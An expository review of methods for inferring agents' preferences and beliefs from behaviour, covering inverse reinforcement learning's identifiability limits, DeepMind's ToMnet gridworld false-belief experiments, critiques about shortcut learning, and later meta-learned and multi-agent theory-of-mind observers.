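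An observer who knows the rewards can instead infer beliefs. This works only where the agent's goal is hardly in doubt. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis players, whose reward for winning a game is clear. Even with known rewards, the observer has to infer 360 beliefs from 30 numbers, and so must also assume that the beliefs follow a pattern with only a few unknowns.

Watching one agent pursue many goals provides more information. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that if an agent can perform well on a wide enough range of tasks, its policy must encode a model of how its environment works. The proof does not show that the agent uses this model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. It also covers only environments that the agent can see in full, so it does not apply to Sally's false belief about her marble.

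### Separating wants from mistakes

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns what it wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They use the term "planner" for the rule that turns a reward into a policy, which contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. The observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, and must split the policy into a planner and a reward.

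Their first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy, because for any reward there is a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed policy. Observing the agent in a second environment doesn't help identify the reward, because such a planner can also produce whatever the agent does there.

Several strange explanations therefore fit the student who usually goes to the Mexican truck. The student might want nothing and act only from habit. Or the student might want only to perform each action as they perform it, much as in the trivial reward. The student might even hate Mexican food and always choose the worst available option. This last explanation negates both the reward and the planner, and the two negations cancel out.

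A program that acted on the wrong explanation of a person's behaviour could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this harm by regret, which is how much better the program could have done for the person than it did. They cite a proof by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the program does, there is some possible reward under which its regret is at least half of the maximum possible.

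An example with two opposite rewards shows why. Suppose a program chooses lunch for the student, and lunches range in worth from −1 to 1. If it brings a lunch that it correctly estimates is worth 0.5, its regret is 0.5. If the student's true reward is the opposite, the same lunch is worth −0.5 and the regret is 1.5. The two regrets add up to 2, the largest possible regret, whichever lunch the program brings, so at least one of them must be 1 or more.

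Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so this program can hardly be shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The strange explanations need programs only slightly longer than that, because a few extra lines can turn a program for the policy into a description of an agent that acts from habit, or one that gets a reward of 1 for whatever it does. Adding a minus sign to both the planner and the reward also lengthens the program very little, so simplicity cannot distinguish a reward from its opposite. These results hold in any programming language that can express such operations briefly.

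Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that an explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer than the strange ones, because it must specify the strength of every bias. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is open to doubt, because if human behaviour comes from something like a reward and a planner, the shortest program for the behaviour might compute both along the way. The reasonable explanation would then be about as short as the strange ones, but we still couldn't identify it by choosing the shortest.

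Yet people often agree about what others want and when they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation, and suggest finding these and building them into programs. They call such assumptions normative because the assumptions concern what counts as a reasonable choice. One might be that people don't consistently act against their own interests, which would rule out explaining a student's lunch choices by saying that she always picks the lunch she likes least.

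Observed behaviour cannot show whether a normative assumption is correct, and people disagree about some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another study, people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambling, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Programs that learn people's typical errors from data also need a starting assumption, such as that people are close to rational.

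### When the assumed choice rule is wrong

Softmax choice is one such assumption, and it describes people only roughly. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far an agent can depart from the assumed rule before the inferred reward becomes misleading. They assume an observer with unlimited data who finds a reward that would produce the agent's policy under the assumed rule. The weaker of their two standards of success requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, while the stricter requires both rewards to rank all possible policies in the same order.

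| Rule the observer assumes | Departures that still give the right best policies | Departures that still give the right ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The agent always acts optimally | None | None |
| Softmax, valuing each action as if the agent will act optimally afterwards | Any rule that gives every action some chance and the best action the highest | Only a different α |
| Softmax with the soft Bellman equation | Some, but with no simple description | Only a different α |

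The middle row is reassuring for an observer who only needs to know what an agent likes best. Suppose a student goes to a favourite truck 80% of the time and to each of two others 10% of the time, regardless of how much the student likes each of those. An observer who assumes softmax will identify the favourite correctly but wrongly conclude that the student likes the other two equally, which will matter when the favourite truck doesn't come and the student has to choose between them.

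Systematic mistakes are more serious. If a student wants to avoid doughnuts but gives in most days, their most common action is not the best one by their own standards. The observer then concludes that the student prefers to eat doughnuts, so the inference fails even the weaker test.

None of the three rules is robust to errors in the transition probabilities or the discount factor. In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a small error of this kind would still lead to a roughly correct reward, but their 2024 analysis showed that this is not guaranteed. They measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. However small the error, they could not guarantee a distance below 0.5, which they describe as very large.

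Shaping shows how a small error in the discount factor can have such a large effect. Let h be 1,000 in one state and zero elsewhere, with a discount factor of 0.90. The shaped reward adds 900 when the agent moves to that state and subtracts 1,000 one step later. The subtraction is worth 900 when discounted back to the time of the move, so the two cancel. If the discount factor is really 0.91, the subtraction is worth 910. This leaves a net loss of 10, which is much larger than the difference between the student's two lunches.

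This is a worst case, and an observer whose prior favours small rewards would consider a reward of 900 very unlikely. Skalse and Abate also proved that tiny errors in the observed policy can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but their proof relies on agents that are almost indifferent between their options, and they expect such agents to be rare. They cite experiments by Lawrence Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of choice led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee, but they don't establish how well inference works with typical people and plausible priors.

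### Predictions that every explanation shares

An observer can also use only the predictions that all the remaining explanations share, without settling on one explanation. Suppose the trucks stay in their original places, but the Mexican truck raises its prices, making lunch there worth 0.5 less to the student. All three rewards in the earlier table then give the same new probability of turning left, 0.62, even though only some of them imply that the student likes Mexican food.

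Rawat and Rust cite work by Myrto Kalouptsidi and colleagues, and by Lars van der Laan and colleagues, that identifies important classes of such predictions. This may be all an economist needs to forecast the effect of a tax. But the approach does not reveal what the person wants, so a program could not use it to work out which lunch to bring the student.

Where the explanations lead to different predictions, the observer can still give a range. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives bounds on what an agent will do in a new environment, given only its past behaviour and the assumption that it acts on an internal model of the world. Such ranges can be too wide to be useful. When the trucks swap places, the three rewards in the table give probabilities of turning left that range from 0.27 to 0.99, and other choices of h would widen this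 to almost the whole interval from 0 to 1.

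## The first meta-learned observer, tested on artificial agents

When several explanations fit an agent's behaviour, a meta-learned observer can favour those that were common among the agents it trained on. This line of work began in 2018 with ToMnet ("theory of mind network"), which Rabinowitz and colleagues built at DeepMind and Google Brain. They tested it only on artificial agents in 11-by-11 gridworlds, and made the agents harder to interpret with each experiment.

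### The task and the three networks

ToMnet trains on many encounters, each with a single agent. In each encounter, it receives records of a few of the agent's past episodes, in gridworlds with different walls and objects. It may also receive the beginning of a current episode in another gridworld, and it must predict how the agent will continue. The records include every state and action, even parts of the gridworld that the agent could not see. They leave out the agent's reward, its policy and any label identifying it.

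In most of the experiments, ToMnet predicts the agent's next action, which objects the agent will consume by the end of the episode, and where the agent will spend its time. The last prediction is a map, called a successor representation, that shows each cell's expected share of the agent's future visits, with later visits weighted less.

Three neural networks divide the work:

C = f(E₁) + f(E₂) + … + f(Eₙ)

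M = g(current episode so far, C)

prediction = h(current state, C, M)

The character net, f, turns each past episode E into a short list of numbers, and the sum of these lists is the character embedding, C. In most experiments, C has two or eight numbers. Because the lists are added, the order of the episodes doesn't matter, and there can be any number of them. With no past episodes, C is zero.

The mental state net, g, processes the current episode so far. Its output, M, has 32 numbers for each of the 121 cells, so it can hold information about particular places. The prediction net, h, combines both embeddings with the current state. In the lunch scene, the character net would process the student's walks on earlier days, and the mental state net would process today's walk up to the corner of the building.

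During training, a program compares each prediction with what the agent then did. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability ToMnet assigned to the actual outcome, so a confident wrong prediction produces a large loss. The program adjusts the weights of all three networks together to reduce this loss, over about 32 million sampled encounters in most of the experiments. After training, the weights stay fixed, and only the embeddings change when ToMnet observes a new agent.

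Rabinowitz and colleagues compare ToMnet's weights to a Bayesian prior and its embedding of an agent to a posterior. Before ToMnet has observed an agent, its predictions reflect what agents in the training population usually do. Each recorded episode then moves the predictions towards how this particular agent behaves. The prior comes from the mix of agents that the researchers chose for training, whereas Ramachandran and Amir wrote theirs down explicitly in their Bayesian method.

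### Random agents and exact Bayesian inference

The simplest agents had no goals. Each one chose among five actions (a step in one of four directions, or staying put) with fixed probabilities, whatever its surroundings. Rabinowitz and colleagues drew these probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate sets of probabilities that sum to one. A single number, here written c, controls how uneven they are. When c is 0.01, almost every agent repeats one action nearly all the time, whereas most agents vary their actions a good deal when c is 3.

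For agents like these, probability theory supplies the best possible prediction. Suppose an observer knows c and has seen N actions by an agent, n of which were steps to the left. The probability that the next action is also a step to the left is:

P(left) = (n + c) / (N + 5c)

| What the observer has seen | Probability of left if c is 0.01 | Probability of left if c is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
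| One step, to the left | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Five steps, all to the left | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The researchers trained a separate ToMnet on 1,000 agents for each value of c. They then showed each network up to ten single actions by a new agent and had it predict the next one. The predictions came close to the exact Bayesian ones, although the networks had neither the formula nor the value of c.

A ToMnet trained on one kind of agent made worse predictions about the other kinds. The table shows why: an observer trained on agents that repeat themselves will give a second step left a probability of 0.96, but agents of the more varied kind take one only a quarter of the time. This is the same misspecification problem as before, except that the wrong assumption comes from the training population instead of a choice rule.

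Training on a mixture of both kinds reduced the problem, because ToMnet learned to infer which kind of agent it was observing. By exact calculation, an agent that goes left twice in a row has about a 0.79 probability of being the repetitive kind if the two kinds are equally common.

Earlier work had led Rabinowitz and colleagues to expect that meta-learning would approximate Bayesian inference, so these results did not surprise them. The experiment is a useful check on the method because the right answer is known.

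### Agents with goals

The next agents pursued rewards in gridworlds that each contained four objects in random places. Consuming an object earned a reward and ended the episode. Each agent got nearly all of its reward from one object, which differed between agents. The penalty was 0.01 for every step and 0.05 for walking into a wall. The agents saw the whole gridworld and planned their routes perfectly.

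Given one complete past episode, ToMnet predicted the agent's next action, choice of object and route in a new gridworld, and its predictions broadly matched the agent's behavior. In a harder version, it was given only a single action from each of up to ten past episodes, and its predictions improved with more actions. Even with no past actions, it did better than chance because all the agents shared some habits, such as moving out of corners and going to the one object they could reach when a wall blocked the others.

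In this version the character embedding had just two numbers, so the researchers could plot each agent as a point. Agents with the same favourite object formed a cluster. ToMnet never received the agents' rewards, and the clusters appeared even when its only task was to predict the next action. The embedding doesn't label the clusters, so the researchers still had to know which agents liked which object to tell what preference each cluster represented.

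Rabinowitz and colleagues then raised the penalty per step from 0.01 to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents. Ten steps now reduced these agents' reward by 5, far more than any object was worth, so they usually went to the nearest one. If an agent made a long trip to the orange object, ToMnet predicted that it would head for orange from anywhere in the next gridworld. If an agent took the green object when green was closest, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take a nearby object again. The predictions differed in this way because only a strong preference explains a long trip, whereas either a liking for green or a high step penalty could explain a short one.

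### Trained agents of three kinds

Inverse reinforcement learning could also handle hand-written planners, because they are easy to describe in equations, but agents that have learned their own policies are less predictable. Rabinowitz and colleagues used deep reinforcement learning to train neural-network agents on a two-part task. Each agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a subgoal and another 1 if it then consumed its favourite of four objects. Consuming any of the other three earned nothing and ended the episode.

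The agents came in three kinds. Blind agents received only their own last action and reward, but could remember earlier ones. Sighted agents without memory saw a window of 5 by 5 cells around them and reacted to it. Sighted agents with memory had the same window and could also remember what they had seen.

Researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents and tested it on 120 new ones. The new agents were less varied than their number suggests, because they came from only 30 networks, all produced by the same training procedures as the first 120 agents. For each kind of agent, the researchers had trained many networks that differed only in their random starting points, discarded the weakest, and used ten to train ToMnet and ten to test it. They then made four agents from each network by switching the colours in its input, so that a network trained to like blue would behave as if it liked pink.

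To find out what each part of ToMnet contributed, the researchers trained versions without the character net, the mental state net or both. They also shuffled the embeddings in the complete version, so that it had to predict one agent's behaviour from another's embedding. The table gives results for the new agents. Its third column converts the loss into the probability that ToMnet typically gave to the action the agent took. Guessing evenly among the five actions would give 0.20.

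| Version of ToMnet | Loss for next action | Probability given to the actual action | Loss for objects consumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state only | 1.12 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| With mental state net | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| With character net | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| With both, character embeddings shuffled | 1.69 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| With both, mental state embeddings shuffled | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

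A probability of 0.48 is better than it looks because the agents chose partly at random, so no observer could have reached 1. The complete version did almost as well on new agents as on the ones it had trained on, where its loss was 0.72. Most of its ability to make predictions about the objects came from past episodes, which show an agent's lasting preferences. When given another agent's character embedding, it did worse than guessing, so it was clearly using what it had learned about the individual.

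ToMnet also inferred which kind of agent it was observing. It predicted that blind agents would keep walking until they hit a wall, then turn; sighted agents without memory would take objects as they came across them; and sighted agents with memory would explore the interior and look for the subgoal.

The researchers could see no pattern in the eight-number character embedding at first. After they added a penalty that limited how much information the embedding could carry, two of the numbers encoded the kind of agent and two encoded its favourite object. The embeddings also unexpectedly divided the sighted agents without memory into two groups, one that followed walls clockwise and one that followed them anticlockwise. Neither the agents' designers nor their training task had specified this, so a researcher modelling the agents by hand would probably have missed it.

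### Objects that move out of sight

To produce false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues set up the gridworld so that when an agent stepped on the subgoal, the other four objects had a 0.1 probability of instantly swapping places. The agent noticed only if the change fell within its window. Otherwise it headed for where it remembered its favourite object being, and corrected its course when it got close enough to see the mistake. This experiment used sighted agents with memory and a 5 by 5 window, 40 for training and 40 for testing.

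The researchers first built a gridworld version of the Sally-Anne test. They steered an agent past its favourite blue object and on to the subgoal, then either swapped the objects or left them alone. They varied the length of the path to control whether the agent could still see the blue object's original place when the swap happened. The swap sharply reduced the agent's probability of turning back towards that place if the agent could see it, but otherwise the probability stayed the same. ToMnet, which saw every swap, predicted this pattern.

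They then checked whether the result held outside the scenes they had designed. They took ordinary episodes in which the agent had seen its favourite object before reaching the subgoal, and compared what the agent would do with and without a swap. A swap often changed the agent's next steps if it happened within two cells, the limit of the agent's window, but not if it happened further away. ToMnet also predicted a much smaller effect from distant swaps than from near ones, but the predicted effect shrank gradually with distance, so it still predicted some reaction to swaps just out of sight. It also predicted that agents would correct their course later.

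Every agent in this experiment had the same window, so the gradual decline is unlikely to reflect uncertainty about how far a given agent could see. ToMnet seems to have learned an approximation, that distant changes usually matter less, rather than a rule about what falls inside the window.

In another version, the agents had windows of different sizes, and ToMnet had to use each agent's past behaviour to estimate how far it could see. It predicted that agents with small windows would miss changes that agents with large windows would notice.

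The most striking result came from a ToMnet trained only on episodes without swaps. When it was tested on episodes with swaps, its predictions followed the same pattern as before. It had never watched an agent walk to a place where an object used to be, so it could not have memorised what agents do after a swap. However, the agents had met swaps during their own training, which may have affected their behaviour even in episodes without swaps. For example, they may have learned to look around more on the way back. Rabinowitz and colleagues describe ToMnet's design as very straightforward and give it no special credit. They think an understanding of false beliefs can come simply from watching competent agents that see only part of their world.

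### Predicting the beliefs that agents report

A prediction of an agent's movement reveals a belief only if the agent is about to act on that belief. Rabinowitz and colleagues therefore trained ToMnet to predict beliefs directly, using as training examples the agents' own estimates of where the subgoal and the four objects were. At every step, an agent assigned a probability to each item being in each of the 121 cells, and to it no longer being in any of them.

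The agents learned to make these reports accurate because training scored them against the items' true positions. Their beliefs could still be false, because an agent couldn't know about a swap it hadn't seen. After reaching the subgoal, a well-trained agent should give a remembered position a probability of about 0.9, since nothing has moved nine times out of ten.

ToMnet was then given a fourth output, trained to match the agents' reports. In the test, its input was only the agents' actions. It predicted that a swap would change an agent's reported belief if it happened inside the window but not outside, and the predicted effect again declined gradually around the edge. It also predicted that agents with smaller windows would report more false beliefs. As before, these results held even when the training data contained no swaps.

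Because these reports don't control the agent's movements, strictly speaking ToMnet learned to predict what an agent would report if asked. Training it this way also requires a large set of known beliefs, which Cuzzolin considers unavailable in any realistic setting with people.

In the character embeddings, blind agents and agents with a 3 by 3 window were easy to tell apart from the rest. Agents with 7 by 7 and 9 by 9 windows largely overlapped, because they rarely behaved differently. A blind agent can't steer towards the object it likes, so its behaviour didn't reveal its preferences, and ToMnet relied on its prior for blind agents.

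### No written reward and no planner

ToMnet interprets a new agent by passing the records through its networks once. Inverse reinforcement learning has to solve a planning problem for each hypothesis, but ToMnet skips this step because it has no explicit reward, choice rule or planner. Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted this speed so that an observer could keep up with a live agent. Machine-learning researchers call the approach amortised inference because the heavy computation happens once, in training, and makes every later inference faster.

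ToMnet also handles agents that are far from rational more easily because it doesn't assume a choice rule. Softmax choice is a poor fit for an agent that follows walls clockwise, and an observer that assumed softmax might infer a reward for being near walls. ToMnet only has to learn that some agents move this way. It also avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of splitting a policy into a planner and a reward, because it predicts the policy directly.

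The drawback is that ToMnet doesn't produce a reward that another program could use. Only the prediction net trained with the character embeddings can use them.

The method also does not remove the mathematical limits on what can be inferred from behaviour. If two kinds of agent behave identically in every recorded episode but differently in the new one, ToMnet can only base its prediction on how common each kind was in training. That works well when the new agent comes from the same population as the training agents, as all the test agents did.

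### Shortcuts, and the controls against them

Rabinowitz and colleagues concluded that ToMnet passes the Sally-Anne test. In *Mind the Gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) question what such results prove. Neural networks often learn shortcuts, which are simple rules that let them score well on a task without having the ability it was meant to test. A network trained to recognise objects in photographs, for example, may rely on the background. Training rewards only the score, so it doesn't favour reasoning about minds over a simpler rule that works as well.

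Their main example is an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers, modelled on work with chimpanzees. Through training, a subordinate agent learned to take food only when a dominant agent could not see it. The subordinate may have worked out what the dominant agent could see, but it could have done equally well with a geometrical rule based on the food's position and the direction the dominant agent was facing.

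Aru and colleagues suggest that ToMnet could have passed its false-belief test in a similar way, by combining positions and distances, though they don't claim to have shown that it did. They also point out that psychologists have the same argument about infants and chimpanzees, and that adults use shortcuts too when they are busy with something else. They worry about how narrowly artificial systems are trained, whereas nobody thinks children acquire a theory of mind by taking the Sally-Anne test repeatedly.

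The objection has since grown stronger, at least for other kinds of system. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* examined theory-of-mind datasets for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Shortcuts alone could achieve up to 99% accuracy on some tasks, and questions about beliefs were especially vulnerable to them.

The 2018 experiments already rule out some shortcuts. ToMnet cannot have memorised individual agents, because it did as well on new ones. It cannot have memorised what agents do after swaps either, because its predictions showed the same pattern when its training contained no swaps. This result also partly answers the complaint about narrow training. A rule that ignores everything beyond a single fixed distance would not explain the results, because ToMnet's predictions varied with the size of each agent's window.

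None of these controls rules out a more flexible geometrical rule. The observer could be estimating how far away this agent reacts to things and disregarding any change beyond that distance. In these gridworlds, whether an agent can see a cell depends only on how far away the cell is. Swaps happened only when the agent reached the subgoal, and the researchers measured their effect from that same moment. A distant swap was therefore always an unseen swap, so the test could not distinguish an observer that tracked what the agent had seen from one that tracked distance.

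The researchers' measure of success adds to the difficulty. They recorded how much a swap changed ToMnet's prediction, so an observer that ignored distant objects would get a perfect score on distant swaps. The predicted belief reports are better evidence, because to get them right ToMnet had to retain the object's earlier location, which is a large part of representing someone's false belief about where it is.

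A different test could separate the two explanations. Suppose the objects swap places in full view of the agent, which then walks ten cells away before the observer makes its prediction. The change is now distant, but the agent knows about it. An observer that tracks what the agent has seen will predict a walk to the new place, while one that disregards distant changes will predict a walk to the old one. *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023) calls the original test simple and proposes one closer to this, in which the observer must recall what each area looked like when the agent last visited it.

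The controls also kept the type of world the same. In *AGENT*, Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues (2021) tested an extended ToMnet on animations of agents that climb ramps and jump over gaps. It was fairly accurate on scenes like those it was trained on, but did much worse on new types of physical layout. An inverse-planning model with built-in knowledge of objects and physics did better on these layouts. The scenes tested goals and effort, and none involved a false belief.

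*Spontaneous Theory of Mind for Artificial Intelligence* (Gurney, Pynadath and Ustun, 2024) raises another objection, that ToMnet's training amounts to a standing prompt about what to attend to, because ToMnet sees the whole gridworld and only ever answers one type of question. People often think about someone else's mind without being prompted, for instance when they notice a stranger searching for something and offer to help. Whether this counts against ToMnet depends on its use, since an observer built to predict an agent's next move doesn't need to decide when to think about that agent's mind.

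Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "theory of mind". Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish between giving the same answers as people and reaching them by the same computation in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. They imagine an engineer who hears that animals show self-recognition by touching a red dot on their forehead after seeing it in a mirror. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes the test, but people learn nothing about self-recognition from the result.

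ToMnet is much less contrived than this robot, since no one programmed its answers. But Rabinowitz and colleagues did not compare its predictions with people's judgements, and they deliberately did not build in a model of how minds produce actions. Their experiments support the claim that ToMnet can predict what agents of a familiar kind will do, and what they will report, when the world has changed without the agents' knowledge. If theory of mind means attributing mental states and predicting behaviour from them, ToMnet clearly does the predicting, but whether anything inside it works as an attributed belief is an open question.

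Aru and colleagues propose to settle such questions by examining the network's internal activity. A researcher can train a simple program, called a probe, to read a quantity such as the object's remembered position from that activity. If the probe succeeds, the researcher disables the part of the network that carries this information and runs the test again. If the predictions stay just as good, the network was probably relying on other information. Shuffling the embeddings was a coarse version of this experiment. It showed that ToMnet needs its record of the current episode to predict well, but that record holds the agent's route and every object's position as well as anything the agent might believe.

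## Later learned observers tested on artificial agents

ToMnet doesn't infer a reward, and inverse reinforcement learning often needs many demonstrations to find a good one. Researchers soon combined the two in methods that train on many tasks, as ToMnet trains on many agents, and learn to infer a new task's reward from a few demonstrations.

### Learning a starting reward

Suppose an observer uses a neural network to turn a picture of the campus into a reward for each spot. After one or two walks, too many rewards fit. The student might have wanted the Mexican truck, any red vehicle, or the patch of tarmac where the truck was parked. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used demonstrations of other tasks to narrow the choice. They looked for starting weights from which a small adjustment leads to a good reward for any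 one task:

φ = θ − η∇L₁(θ)

Choose θ to make the sum of L₂(φ) over all training tasks as small as possible.

Here θ is the list of starting weights, and φ is the list after adjustment to one task. L₁ measures how improbable some of that task's demonstrations are under Ziebart's maximum entropy model. ∇ gives the direction in which L₁ rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the weights the opposite way, and η sets how far. L₂ is the same measure for demonstrations of the task that were not used in the adjustment.

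The starting reward therefore doesn't have to explain any task by itself. In simulated houses, Xu and colleagues gave the program five demonstrations of each new task. In the harder tasks, where an agent had to pick up an object and carry it somewhere, the starting reward led to success in 6% of tasks before adjustment and 52% afterwards. A network that began from random weights reached 42%, and one that began from the best single reward for all the training tasks reached 37%. A single reward averages over different goals, so it can fail to describe any of them, as it would if half the students loved Mexican food and half loved Korean food.

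The advantage was smaller in tasks that only required walking to a target (91% against 88%). In a second, simpler world, learning from random weights caught up after about 20 demonstrations. A good prior should behave this way, because it matters most when data are scarce. Ramachandran and Amir wrote their prior by hand, but here it is learned from the training tasks. The adjusted reward stays close to θ, much as a posterior based on little evidence stays close to its prior. Xu and colleagues describe this as only a coarse approximation for deep networks.

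### Inferring a reward from one demonstration

That method requires demonstrations to be grouped by task, and it solves a planning problem at every adjustment. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that works without this grouping. One network converts a single demonstration into a context variable, a short list of numbers that represents the task. A second network uses the context variable to assign a reward to every state and action. The context variable resembles ToMnet's character embedding, except that it determines a reward.

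The second network could ignore the context variable and learn one average reward. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues added a training condition that the first network should be able to recover the context from the path of a simulated agent following the reward for that context.

They then tested whether the inferred rewards transferred. In one test, a program saw a single demonstration of a route through a maze to a new target, and the researchers moved the barrier to the other side. An agent trained on the inferred reward scored −9.0, close to the expert's −5.4. Policies that imitated the demonstrations scored about −29 because they kept steering towards the old gap. In another test, the researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged walker. An agent trained on the inferred reward scored 153, less than half of the expert's 331, while every alternative scored below zero.

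Skalse and Abate proved that nobody can guarantee such transfer for rewards in general. These tests succeeded within narrow families of tasks, such as reaching different targets in one maze, and the program had already learned during training what kind of reward to expect. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later built on the context variable because it lets a program learn from behaviour recorded earlier. All three methods assume the demonstrator knows the state of the world, so they would treat behaviour caused by a false belief as evidence of a preference.

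### Lasting traits and changing intentions

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, returned to predicting behaviour directly. ToMnet feeds its character embedding into a prediction network shared by all agents. Their observer instead uses an agent's past episodes to generate some of the prediction network's weights, so each agent in effect gets its own predictor. These weights change with each new episode the observer receives, although the agents' actual traits stay fixed.

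The agents searched a gridworld for a key and a door of their favourite colour. There were 32 types of agent, one for each combination of four favourite colours, four sizes of visual field and two search methods. Some agents wandered at random, while others guessed where an object was and went to check. At each step an agent was finding an object, going to it or picking it up, and during training it signalled to the observer which of these it was doing.

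When the training mixed all the types, the new observer identified the current intention of the guessing agents 82% of the time, compared with 76% for ToMnet. The order of training made a much bigger difference. In two other versions, the observer trained on one group of types at a time, without returning to earlier groups. Its accuracy on the wandering agents' intentions fell from 91% to between 47% and 56%, and ToMnet's fell from 88% to between 37% and 53%. Nguyen and colleagues consider this kind of training more realistic, so the high scores depend partly on the experimenter being able to shuffle the whole population, which is easy in simulation.

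### Teammates who infer each other's goals

The agents discussed so far act alone. In a team, what one member does also depends on what it thinks the others want. Most earlier methods for inferring a team's rewards assumed that the members already knew each other's rewards. In *Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Wu, Sequeira and Pynadath (2023) dropped this assumption.

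Their method starts with a few hand-written reward profiles, such as caring only about one's own tasks or only about helping. At each step, it uses Bayes' rule to infer which profile a member's actions suggest, and treats the result as what a teammate might believe by then. It then applies maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to each member in turn, while simulating the other member according to those beliefs.

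In the test, a simulated medic and explorer searched a gridworld for victims. A victim could leave only if both agents were in the same place and chose to evacuate at the same time. Wu and colleagues wrote the agents' rewards, recorded 16 runs of 25 steps, and compared the inferred rewards with the true ones. The table shows the medic's results when the true reward was not among the profiles.

| What the reward counts | True weight | Inferred weight | Average count per run with true reward | Average count per run with inferred reward |
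|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 0.06 | 0.16 | 2.40 | 2.06 |
| Treating victims | 0.19 | 0.29 | 2.97 | 2.94 |
| Evacuating victims | 0.63 | 0.28 | 2.94 | 2.66 |
| Waiting | 0.03 | 0.26 | 8.97 | 7.78 |
| Calling for help | 0.03 | 0.01 | 4.78 | 4.44 |

The inferred reward reproduces the medic's behaviour quite well, but it makes waiting almost as valuable as evacuating. The medic often has to wait for the explorer before it can evacuate anyone, so it is hard to tell from its behaviour whether it waits for that reason or because waiting is itself rewarding. If the medic could evacuate victims alone, the true reward would give it little reason to wait, but the inferred one would still reward waiting. Errors about the explorer don't explain the problem, because the weights were similar (0.25 for evacuating and 0.27 for waiting) when the method was given the explorer's exact reward.

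The inferred weights also depended on the choice of profiles, and they never settled when the method assumed that each agent believed its teammate wanted the opposite of its true goals.

*MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the hand-written profiles with the observer's own experience. A MetaMind agent has access to its own goal and belief, which are lists of numbers inside its network, so it can train two inverse predictors on its own past behaviour. One infers a goal from a series of actions, and the other infers a belief from an action and a goal. The agent then puts the inferred goal and belief through its own policy, and training penalises any difference between the resulting action and the one it took. Finally, the agent applies both predictors to its teammates, combines the results and plans several steps ahead.

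This approach depends on the teammates being like the observer. Wang and colleagues proved that an agent choosing from a finite list of goals will pick the right one if

δ < γ/2

where δ measures how differently the two agents form beliefs and act, and γ measures how far the behaviour expected under the true goal differs from that expected under the most similar alternative. Goals that lead to nearly the same behaviour therefore require nearly identical agents.

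The theorem covers only goals, and the check on beliefs is weak. An inferred belief passes if it would lead to the observed action, but quite different beliefs can lead to the same action. A "belief" here is a compressed version of what the agent observes, not a set of probabilities.

MetaMind was tested on 13 maps from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from a strategy game in which each agent sees only part of the map. It had the highest win rate on nine of them. On one map where three units face five, it won 80% of battles, compared with 72% for MARIE, a competing method whose agents share information during training, and 46% for a system whose agents send each other messages. MARIE was slightly ahead on the other four maps, where both won more than 90% of battles.

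The difference was larger when the researchers replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from another training run. After a little further training, MetaMind's median win rate averaged 63% over eight maps, against 26% for MARIE. This is good evidence that MetaMind copes with unfamiliar partners, but only indirect evidence about the beliefs it infers, because a team can also win more often by planning better.

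### Separate outputs for beliefs and desires

Doering and colleagues compared inferred beliefs with the true ones. Their simulated town has 24 destinations, four in each of six categories such as food, study and exercise. For every trip, the simulator draws a category according to the agent's preferences, then picks a destination in that category that the agent believes is open. The agent walks there by a nearly shortest route. In the training data, an agent mistakes up to five open destinations for closed ones.

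The observer is a neural network that receives ten of the agent's past trips, its five most recent trips and the current route so far. It has three outputs:

desires = d(past trips)

beliefs = b(past trips, recent trips)

destination = h(desires, beliefs, current route)

The first output gives the agent's preference for each of the 24 destinations, and the second gives the probability that the agent believes each one is open. If an agent often used to visit a gym but hasn't been there recently, the observer can infer that the agent may think it has closed.

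ToMnet's prediction net uses embeddings whose numbers have no fixed meaning. Here, earlier trips can affect the predicted destination only through the desires and beliefs, so a researcher can change one entry, for example by marking the gym as believed closed, and see how the prediction changes. The drawback is that training requires the agents' true desires and beliefs, which the simulator supplies.

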